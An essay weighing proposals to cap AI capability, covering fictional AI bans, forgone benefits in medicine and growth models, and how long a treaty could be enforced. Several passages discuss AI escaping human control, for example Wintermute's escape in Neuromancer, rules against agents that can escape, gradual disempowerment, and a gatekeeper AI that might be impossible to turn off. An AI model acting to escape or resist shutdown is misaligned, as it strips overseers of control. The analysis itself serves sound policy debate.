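| World | Forbidden | Enforcers | Who gets round it | Imagined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* | Inventions from the 271 years before the ban | Magistrates | The king, who repeals it | Half the population in civil war, then medieval living standards |
| *Dune* | Machines in the likeness of a human mind | Religion and custom | Ix and its rich customers | Reliance on a few trained minds and one drug |
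| *Neuromancer* | AI that makes itself more intelligent | Turing police | A rich family and its own AI | Little that ordinary people notice |
| *Star Trek: Picard* | Synthetic beings | The Federation | A scientist in exile | Lost research and at least one child's life |
| Dath ilan | Fast computers and open AI research | Government and Keepers | Hardly anyone | A hidden history and no public debate |

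Novelists are good at exposing assumptions because they have to fill in details that a campaigner can leave vague. The category "dangerous machines" becomes less clear when somebody has to decide whether it includes the mangle. Many proposals for a ceiling on AI assume that people will be safe once the machines obey, but a reader of *Dune* will want to know who owns the machines that remain legal. The loyal assistants and publicly built systems that Aguirre proposes would partly answer that question.

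These fictional worlds can't show that a society would work, because the author chooses both the policy and its results. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, years before he published anything about dath ilan. He argued that a story feels like a case the reader has observed, even though the author invented every event in it. Nonfiction scenarios of how governments might prevent superintelligence share this weakness, although they at least offer reasons for each step.

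Authors also leave things out on purpose. Herbert told McNelly that he had explained the Spacing Guild just enough for readers to know it existed, because he wanted them to imagine the rest. This helps to explain why people remember *Dune*, but it also means nobody can check whether the empire could feed itself.

These stories are also weak evidence that real bans would fail, even though characters break or repeal nearly all of the fictional ones. The plot of Gibson's Neuromancer depends on Wintermute's escape, and a novel in which the Turing police successfully enforced the ban for centuries would have been hard to sell.

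## How much of AI's promised benefit such a world could capture

How much benefit a ceiling on AI capability would forgo depends largely on what is slowing progress down. If the slow part is thinking, much stronger AI could transform a field, and a ceiling would forgo most of the gain. A ceiling would matter less where progress depends on waiting for patients to recover or for engineers to build a power line, because stronger AI would face the same delays.

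### A drug programme with faster discovery

Amdahl's law, the bottleneck formula behind Branwen's argument about human approval, also applies here. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a drug programme takes 12 years, with 5 in discovery and 7 in trials. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, that stage takes six months and the whole programme takes 7.5 years. Making discovery instant would save only another six months, because the trials would still take 7 years.

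Amodei's main prediction amounts to making biology about ten times faster, which would cut this programme to little more than a year. Under the formula, that is possible only if AI speeds up at least 90% of the work, and discovery is only 42% of it. His forecast therefore depends on how much AI can speed up trials.

Faster discovery doesn't necessarily mean more drugs. Suppose hospitals can start trials of only 100 new drugs a year, and 12 of those are eventually approved, which is about the usual rate. If discovery takes six months instead of five years, patients get each drug four and a half years sooner, but they still get only 12 new drugs a year. To get more, researchers have to test better candidates or run more trials.

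| | Years per drug | Approvals per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 | 12 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 7.5 | 12 |
| Also, 88% of candidates pass phase 1 | 7.5 | 21 |
| Also, 80% pass phase 2 instead of 40% | 7.5 | 42 |
| Also, trials take 3 years instead of 7 | 3.5 | 42 |

The 88% is the phase 1 success rate of AI-discovered drugs so far, in a small sample. Advocates of stronger AI expect the largest gains in the last two rows, from better targets and shorter trials.

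Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug twice as effective needs a quarter as many, perhaps 300 instead of 1,200. AI might also find an early sign of success, such as a change in a blood test, that regulators would accept instead of a year of breathing tests.

But a small trial can miss rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000, doctors need to treat about 3,000 people. A simulation of the human body might eventually predict such reactions, but researchers would have to check its predictions against results from many real patients before relying on it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for building superintelligence fairly soon, but he doubts that AI just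 short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass trials and then reach patients around the world.

Researchers can also improve success rates without stronger AI. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. Specialised tools such as AlphaGenome could help find more of these links, so at least part of the gain in phase 2 seems achievable below the ceiling.

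### Field by field

The table gives rough judgements of the share of the benefits stronger AI could deliver in its first ten years that a world with a ceiling would capture. Nobody has measured this share, and it depends on whether the ceiling allows general-purpose models.

| Field | Narrow systems alone | With general models that people direct | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | A small part | Most | Choosing problems and checking results |
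| Biology and medicine | Perhaps half | More than half | Patient data and trials |
| Energy and materials | More than half | Most | Building and manufacturing |
| Education | A good part | Nearly all | Pupils' effort and adults' time |
| Economic growth | A small part | Very uncertain | Work that still needs people |

In mathematics, a limit on AI that allowed only narrow systems would give up a lot, but one that allowed today's general models would keep most of the recent results. Stronger AI could also prove results that current models can't, and write and maintain large programs with hardly any help. Companies would gain a good deal from such programs, though someone would still have to decide what the programs should do.

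In medicine, clinical trials would delay the benefits of stronger AI for much of its first decade, as they would for narrow AI. The gap between the two would probably widen later, as drugs that only stronger AI could have designed reached patients. Some of the largest gains need no new discoveries. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, although bed nets, drugs and now vaccines can prevent most of those deaths.

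Specialised AI has been useful in energy for years. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its software had cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres by up to 40%, and better weather forecasts help grid operators plan for wind and solar power. But if a power station takes one year to design and nine years to permit, build and connect to the grid, instant design only shortens the project from ten years to nine. Stronger AI might invent a much cheaper battery or control robots that build the power station, but a factory would still have to make the battery, and developing the robots is a separate engineering problem.

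Narrow tutoring programs were good before language models arrived. In a 2011 review, the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn found that programs that guide students through each step of a problem were nearly as effective as human tutors. General models extend tutoring to almost any subject, but they can do the student's work instead of teaching.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils help from GPT-4 in mathematics. Those with an ordinary chat window did 48% better on practice problems, but 17% worse than other pupils in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm but didn't raise exam scores. Superintelligence would probably not help much here, since GPT-4 could already do the mathematics.

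Poor countries can also grow by adopting technology that rich countries already have. Amodei's dream scenario of 20% growth a year would multiply incomes by five in about nine years. At 10%, roughly what China managed for three decades, the same increase would take 17 years. No large country has kept up 20% growth for a decade, but a government that can achieve 10% with existing technology doesn't have to wait for superintelligence. The extra eight years would still matter a great deal to people living on a few dollars a day.

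### What the growth models assume

Economists disagree far more about growth in rich countries. One of the lowest estimates is in Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. His column *Don't Believe the AI Hype* puts these at 4.6% and 14.4%, which gives a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. The published version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* keeps this figure and argues that even it may be too high.

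Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. OECD economists fall in between, at 0.25 to 0.6 points, according to a comparison in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). Acemoglu counts savings on tasks people already do, so his method leaves out new medicines and inventions. If he is nevertheless right about the total, a ceiling would cost the economy very little.

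Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have a different reason for expecting slow gains. They treat the economy as a chain of tasks with weak links, so that abundance in one task can't make up for scarcity in another. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show that GDP then rises by a factor of

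(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When σ is 0.5, this is the bottleneck formula with instant automation. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would make the country about 2% richer. Half of all paid labour accounts for a third of GDP, so if AI did that half infinitely well, the gain would be 50%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which reduces the 50% gain to less than 20%.

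They also simulate growth as machines take over more tasks, including research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. No real economy could have infinite incomes, so the model doesn't apply at that point, but the contrast shows how much growth depends on whether machines can do the last few essential tasks.

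Their history of automation is less comforting for supporters of a strict ceiling. They estimate that if the US had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept getting better at the ones they already did, its economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then. A ceiling on AI would be less restrictive, because permitted tools could still take on new tasks, but the closer it came to stopping new automation, the more growth the economy would lose.

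The 87% figure is fragile because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks people had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half what those answers implied, machine productivity in American private business grew only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity, instead of 3.6.

The paper is also still changing. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put that gap at 5 points or more across the industries studied. The March version puts it at 3 or more, on a slightly different measure. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses an earlier draft in which output was just 4% higher by 2040. In July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) described a version whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The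 blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Jones still expects modest effects for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), gives much larger estimates. In the model, spending on chips and research increases the share of tasks AI can do, which raises output, and part of that output pays for more AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth may pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. If investment is slower and displaced workers cannot change jobs, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

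GATE also has weak links, but its default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. Using that value in Jones and Tonetti's formula would raise the gain from perfectly automating a third of the economy from less than 20% to nearly 90%. A modest change in σ, whose value is uncertain, therefore explains a good part of the disagreement. Most of the rest comes from GATE's assumption that AI can replace people in every task, although many tasks would need robots, as Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* concedes.

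The default simulation also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. But GATE leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, and including it would raise the predicted growth. Users can cap training runs in the model, so someone could directly estimate how much benefit would be lost under a cap, though the estimate would have all the same problems.

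Only one of these models, from Sytsma's (2025) RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, was built to compare the two futures. The report describes a "Tool World", where specialised systems assist people, and an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and researchers. Agent World grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster from 2025 to 2045. Tool World gains only about 0.2 points from AI.

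In Sytsma's simulations, Agent World's economy in 2045 is on average three to four times the size of Tool World's, but a few extreme runs raise that average. At the median difference in growth, 2.6 percentage points, it would be only about two-thirds larger. The model's assumptions nearly guarantee that Agent World comes out ahead, since human population growth limits research only in Tool World. Sytsma also assumes that somebody has solved the safety problem, so his figures are an upper bound on what the world would lose under a ceiling on AI capability.

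He estimates that Tool World would need other benefits, such as greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP to make up for the lost growth. If a catastrophe would destroy output worth a total of 30 years of current GDP, the ceiling would make up for the lost growth by reducing the chance of that catastrophe by 4 to 9 percentage points, even without counting the lives saved. People who put the total risk at 1% would therefore not find the ceiling worthwhile, though people who put it at 20% could find it well worth having.

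### The cost of delay

Even a temporary ceiling could lead to the loss of many lives. Bostrom has written about this loss twice, starting from different moral assumptions, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who might ever live. Advanced technology could support an immense number of happy lives in other star systems, so each year of delay loses an enormous amount of value. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, and extinction would lose all of that value. Bostrom estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The argument therefore puts safety far ahead of speed, even if that means a long delay. But it counts strongly against never developing the technology, which would be almost as bad as extinction.

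His 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it at once carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, people can expect to live longer with it whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

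or whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The limit also falls if people care less about the distant future. With the 3% yearly discount that Bostrom uses in several of his models, it is about 44%. With both that discount and only 20 extra years, it is about 15%.

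Launching later is another option, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a steady percentage each year. Without discounting, his formula gives these delays.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
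| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Most of the delays are short and end with substantial risk remaining. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. When progress is slower, the acceptable risk is even higher, because people would otherwise die of old age while they waited.

Discounting and risk aversion lengthen the delays, while a better life after the launch shortens them. In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once scientists can study a real AGI, and recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. By then companies would already have built what Aguirre wants to prohibit, so this proposal is very different from a ceiling.

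Critics object first to the gamble. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position abhorrent. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. An average also leaves out differences between the people who bear the risk. Bostrom acknowledges that old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones, and that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. A government that launched at a 19% risk would impose that risk on everyone, including those who would refuse it.

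A second reply is that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately leaves out future generations, whose interests would outweigh everything it counts by the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*. When the paper was discussed on LessWrong, a commenter complained that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that the interests of people alive today may be one part of a more plausible overall view. That seems fair, since most parents would care about their own deaths but wouldn't gamble their grandchildren's existence to avoid them.

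The third reply is that waiting keeps both options open, as Aguirre argues. Binder (2021) tests this in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, taking into account the risk of other disasters. Waiting another year makes sense as long as that year's safety research reduces the risk from launching AGI by more than the year's risk from other disasters. If those disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, it is worth waiting a year to cut the AI risk from 10% to 9%, but barely worth waiting to cut it from 1% to 0.9%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking. He also warns that people who care mainly about their own survival have reason to accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should.

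Medical tools can reduce the number of people who die waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, developed without AGI, that within five years cuts age-related decline by 90%. Most people could then expect to live through a 50-year delay, and the number of deaths would be comparable to that from less than ten years of waiting today. He considers such a breakthrough unlikely soon. Still, the possibility gives supporters of a delay a good reason to fund ageing research, where the same narrow tools would save lives and allow more time for safety research.

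### Pandemics and other disasters

A ceiling on AI capability could also deprive people of protection. Bostrom points out that superintelligence might counter new biological weapons and help governments avoid wars, so a pause would leave people exposed to these dangers for longer. This objection is stronger than the one about lost income, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to benefit from a later, safer launch of superintelligence.

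Some defences don't need superintelligence. Buterin's air filters and home tests would slow an outbreak with existing technology, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the FDA didn't authorise it until December. Faster design could have saved at most two days. To deliver the vaccine much sooner, stronger AI would have had to shorten the eleven months of testing and manufacturing, which had much the same bottlenecks as for other drugs.

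Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance that humanity's future is destroyed over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic, and about 1 in 10,000 from natural disasters. These are one expert's guesses. If they are right, delaying superintelligence by ten years would add roughly a 0.3% chance of such a pandemic, even if superintelligence would have removed that danger completely. If the delay also reduced the risk from AI by one percentage point, that reduction would be about three times as large as the added pandemic risk.

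But the danger may not stay constant. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm. Nearly all of an economy's tasks must improve before it grows much faster, whereas an attacker needs to exploit only one weak link, for example by using an AI skilled at software to hack a virology laboratory. Supporters of a ceiling can cite this as a reason to stop before AI gets stronger, since the dangers would arrive before the wealth. But some of the systems they would allow can already help attackers. If those systems raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic to 1%, a ten-year delay would carry a risk of nearly 10%, about as large as the risk Ord assigns to AI.

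## Whether the arrangement could last

Every estimate of the harms and benefits of delaying superintelligence assumes that the limit on AI capabilities lasts. If the limit failed after ten years, people would have gone without some cures and income and might still face an uncontrolled superintelligence.

Proposals differ on how long the arrangement would have to last. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) proposes a moratorium until experts and policymakers are confident that stronger systems are safe. *A Narrow Path* (2024), published by ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, aims for at least 20 years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think a halt may have to last decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research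 Institute (MIRI), the charity whose earlier plans Karnofsky criticised.

| Proposal | Ceiling | Are agents allowed? | Intended duration | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that outperforms everyone at essentially everything | Yes | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that exceeds people in most domains, plus a pause at 10²⁵ operations | Yes, unless they deceive people or modify themselves | Permanent ban, temporary pause | A new US department |
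| Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations in total, 10²⁰ per second | Yes, with strict liability if they are also general and highly capable | No date | National regulators, controls on chips and an international agency |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence | Yes, unless they can escape or improve AI | At least 20 years | National regulators, then international institutions |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ operations | No separate rule | Until experts and policymakers are confident | Member states |
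| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | Yes, on existing models | Possibly decades | A coalition led by the US and China |
| Buterin's emergency brake | 1 to 10% of the world's computing power | No separate rule | A year or two | Three international bodies |
| Suleyman's programme | AI that people could not control | Yes, with limited autonomy | No date | Microsoft itself |

Caps on the computing used to train AI vary by a factor of a million. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than national laws, mostly between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. Training GPT-4 took more than any of these thresholds, while AlphaFold took far less and would fall under most of them.

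### Twenty years to prepare

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In the safety phase, countries would pass laws to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. National regulators would license large training runs, and in extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. The stability phase would add international institutions, so that the laws survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue groups to build superintelligence in secret.

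In the flourishing phase, scientists would learn to measure intelligence properly and engineer AI that is safe by design. The goal is "transformative AI under human control", so the plan is to delay powerful AI rather than give it up for good.

ControlAI would also forbid AI systems from playing a major role in improving other AI systems, and this may be the hardest rule to apply. An assistant could still correct typos in a researcher's code or write trivial functions. It is less clear whether the rule would allow it to write a program that tries out a hundred training settings, if the researcher then edited that program. Programming agents are now so common that a strict reading of the rule would disrupt most AI research, while a loose one would prohibit very little.

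### Better tools make the ceiling easier to break

Aguirre admits that better training methods would weaken his caps even if everyone obeyed them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. They would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and leave runs below 10²² unsupervised. At that rate, in a little over four years an unsupervised run could produce a model as capable as the largest they would permit today.

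The limit on hardware would weaken even sooner. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move them to a monitored facility. Two and a half years later, inspectors would have to monitor single chips to give the same assurance. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so after another year or two inspectors would have to consider home computers too.

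Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Permitted tools would speed this up. A program that finds better designs for ordinary computer chips could probably improve AI chips too, and an agent that writes medical software can also write software for AI training experiments.

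Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as computing. They would supervise or ban work on more efficient AI chips, training spread across scattered computers, and methods that make general models much stronger. Researchers could still work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

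The restrictions would help a great deal if they worked. If they slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.2, inspectors would have 15 years, instead of two and a half, before they had to monitor single chips.

Many more people could do the forbidden work if AI did the difficult parts for them. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, and programming agents have improved a lot since the plan came out in November 2025. A treaty signed now might have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. The plan leaves out controls on use because they would be more invasive.

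### When cheating pays

A country that secretly carried on while everyone else obeyed could gain a large advantage. Suppose it gains *G* if nobody catches it and loses *L*, through sanctions or worse, if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating pays when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

If a cheater gains 10 when undetected and loses 30 when caught, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 25%. If the gain is 90, the chance has to reach 75%. Governments could increase the penalty instead, but they would have to raise it from 30 to 270 for a 25% chance of detection to be enough.

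The gain would probably grow with time, because better training methods would bring a secret project closer to success. The loss could shrink. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how ControlAI's plan might fail in China, points out that China still has trouble making the most advanced chips at scale, so it has good reason to protect its access to foreign markets. Once it can make enough of its own, sanctions will hurt it less.

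Local officials might also cheat without the national government's approval. After China introduced a clean-air plan in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A laboratory with friends in local government might train several models below the threshold and merge them later.

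Other countries have abandoned treaties too. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it wanted missile defences, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build nuclear weapons. The essay suggests the US and its leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than China.

MIRI's proposal relies on trust as little as possible. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every supervised training run on site. Members could demand inspections at short notice, and the two countries would keep using their own spies. If sanctions and other pressure failed, members could attack a facility that was trying to build superintelligence.

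A member could leave after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to help the other members make sure it kept no capacity to build superintelligence. A government that wants to build it has little reason to cooperate, and the chips it already owns would let it move quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If governments destroyed all the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but then nobody could use existing AI.

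The most persuasive reply to the fear of cheating is that a country that secretly built a superintelligence might be destroyed by it. The calculation in favor of cheating assumes that a country can control whatever it builds. Suppose its leaders see a 10% chance that the superintelligence would destroy the country, and they count this as a loss of 1,000. The gain of 90 from cheating then becomes an expected loss of 19 (0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −19), even if nobody detects it.

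A treaty needs far less enforcement if leaders believe superintelligence is dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 the American and Chinese governments were not worried enough to agree to a halt.

### A small risk every year

Even excellent enforcement has to succeed every year. If the chance of failure is constant, the chance that the ceiling is still in place falls by the same proportion each year.

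| Yearly chance of failure | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

The yearly chance that the ceiling fails may change. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years as training gets cheaper, the ceiling has a 73% chance of lasting 50 years but only a 27% chance of lasting 70. The yearly chance could also fall if countries get used to inspecting each other and people come to regard superintelligence as they now regard biological weapons.

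Fairly ordinary institutions could maintain a 20-year delay in building superintelligence. Giving it up permanently would require enforcement that keeps improving, because any fixed yearly risk of failure makes eventual failure almost certain.

### Losing influence without superintelligence

People could lose control of their societies even if nobody cheated. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials who apply the law with some judgement, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of this work, leaders would lose much less by ignoring the public.

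States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what might happen. They depend less on taxes from their citizens and can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and it could also automate its police and army.

None of this requires an AI system to seek power. Companies hand decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, which is the commercial pull towards agents that Branwen described. States do the same to keep up with other states. As companies grow stronger, they can spend more on lobbying against rules that would slow the process.

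Sharing the wealth might not restore people's influence. Aguirre and the Foresight Institute's scenarios both call for citizens to receive dividends from AI, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer depends on them. A pensioner in such a country might be richer than today and still be unable to stop the government from cutting her income.

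"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue. But it expects such limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps", because the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get round it.

Supporters of a strict ceiling can reasonably reply that the argument depends on AI that can do nearly all cognitive work better than people. As Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out, earlier machines took over specific tasks and left people to do more complex ones. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to decide what to calculate. If all AI stayed narrow, employers would still need workers, who would keep their wages and their ability to strike.

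*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted, and a ceiling would interrupt it. This objection is much weaker if the ceiling allows general-purpose models, or large collections of services like Drexler's, which together might do most jobs while each stays below the ceiling. Companies would also keep adopting existing systems for years after progress stopped.

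### Recipes for ruin

A ceiling on AI would leave the rest of science free to advance, and the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that advance is dangerous in itself. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he worries about "recipes for ruin", which are cheap, simple instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage.

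Nobody knows of such a recipe today. But a few decades before Hiroshima, hardly anyone suspected that bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city. Scientists have also made mousepox far deadlier by accident, and researchers later made it lethal even to vaccinated mice.

Nielsen thinks the amount of power a technology gives people matters more than who controls it. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, was a Japanese cult that tried to obtain weapons to kill nearly everyone, and a group like that could do terrible damage with a perfectly obedient system. A tool that is very good at designing medicines may also help someone design a poison. This is awkward for supporters of tool AI, because their main promise is that people will stay in control.

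However, Nielsen is mainly concerned about superintelligence, which he expects to make such discoveries happen sooner. If it weren't coming soon, he says, he would probably leave the problem to future generations. On his view, then, a ceiling on AI capability removes the most urgent part of the danger, though permitted tools may still speed up dangerous science somewhat.

People could also use the extra time to prepare. Whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on existing defences, since a virus that would devastate one population may be harmless to one that is immune. That supports Buterin's case for building defences first, along with strict controls on who may use the most dangerous biological tools. But Nielsen thinks there may be recipes that no defence can stop. If so, the only protection would be to hold back the science that leads to them.

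### Watching everyone

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom examines how far a society might have to go to protect itself from dangerous technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which bring both benefit and harm. A black ball would be a technology that destroys any civilisation that invents it, unless that civilisation has unusually strong protections.

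In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make an atomic bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't have banned glass, metal and electricity, and sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. Some people would cause mass destruction if they could, so a single weapon that was cheap enough would devastate civilization. He thinks nobody can be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

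Extremely effective policing and global governance would stabilise such a world. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and alerts human officers if somebody seems to be building a weapon. He recognises that a tyrant could abuse such a system, and he doesn't recommend introducing it now. Narrow AI would make the surveillance affordable, because specialised systems recognise speech and images well.

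In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, describes three ways of preventing superintelligence indefinitely. He presents them as possible futures and doesn't recommend any of them.

- A gatekeeper AI is itself a superintelligence. Its only goal is to stop anyone from building another, while interfering with human life as little as possible.
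- In the surveillance state, which Tegmark names after Orwell's *1984*, human rulers ban certain kinds of AI research and watch everyone to enforce the ban.
- In a return to simpler technology, people live somewhat like the Amish and no longer have the industry to build advanced computers.

The gatekeeper could be the least intrusive in daily life, but somebody would have to build a superintelligence and get its goal exactly right. Anyone who could do that safely would have solved much of the problem that the ceiling is meant to avoid. If people later changed their minds, they might be unable to turn it off.

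A surveillance state could enforce a ban on superintelligence without using one, but only if its rulers obeyed the ban themselves. In *Dune* the emperor secretly uses a forbidden machine, and real rulers would face the same temptation. Giving up modern technology instead would mean losing the medicines and prosperity that supporters of tool AI want. It would also fail if one country kept its factories, because that country could easily dominate the others.

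### Whether lighter means would be enough

Much milder measures are available, and they restrict far fewer people.

| Measure | Who loses freedom | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and liability | AI companies | A developer ignores the law or moves abroad |
| Monitoring of large data centres | Owners of many AI chips | Dangerous training becomes possible on a few chips |
| Limits on research | AI and chip researchers | Others rediscover the methods, perhaps with AI's help |
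| Constant surveillance | Everybody | The people in charge break the rules |
| A gatekeeper AI | Everybody, perhaps permanently | Its goal turns out to be wrong |
| Simpler technology | Everybody | One group keeps its machines |

Licences and monitored data centres would probably be enough to prevent superintelligence for the next few years if the main powers agreed on them, because training the strongest models takes thousands of specialised chips. Most people would notice little difference.

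Limits on research are a more serious loss. A scientist could break the law by publishing a better training method, even if she never built anything with it. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear research is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

They also concede that an authoritarian government could misuse the powers to monitor training and track researchers. They would reduce the danger by defining these powers narrowly and sharing control among several countries. They add that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. This is a strong argument for anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years, but someone who thinks it is a century away has much less reason to accept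 the monitoring now.

But leaving researchers unrestricted may lead to less freedom for everyone else later. If dangerous training becomes possible on home computers, governments will have to either give up the ceiling or monitor people's homes. Restricting a few tens of thousands of specialists could postpone that choice for many years, and a 20-year delay might end before governments had to make it. A permanent ban could postpone it only while training stayed expensive.
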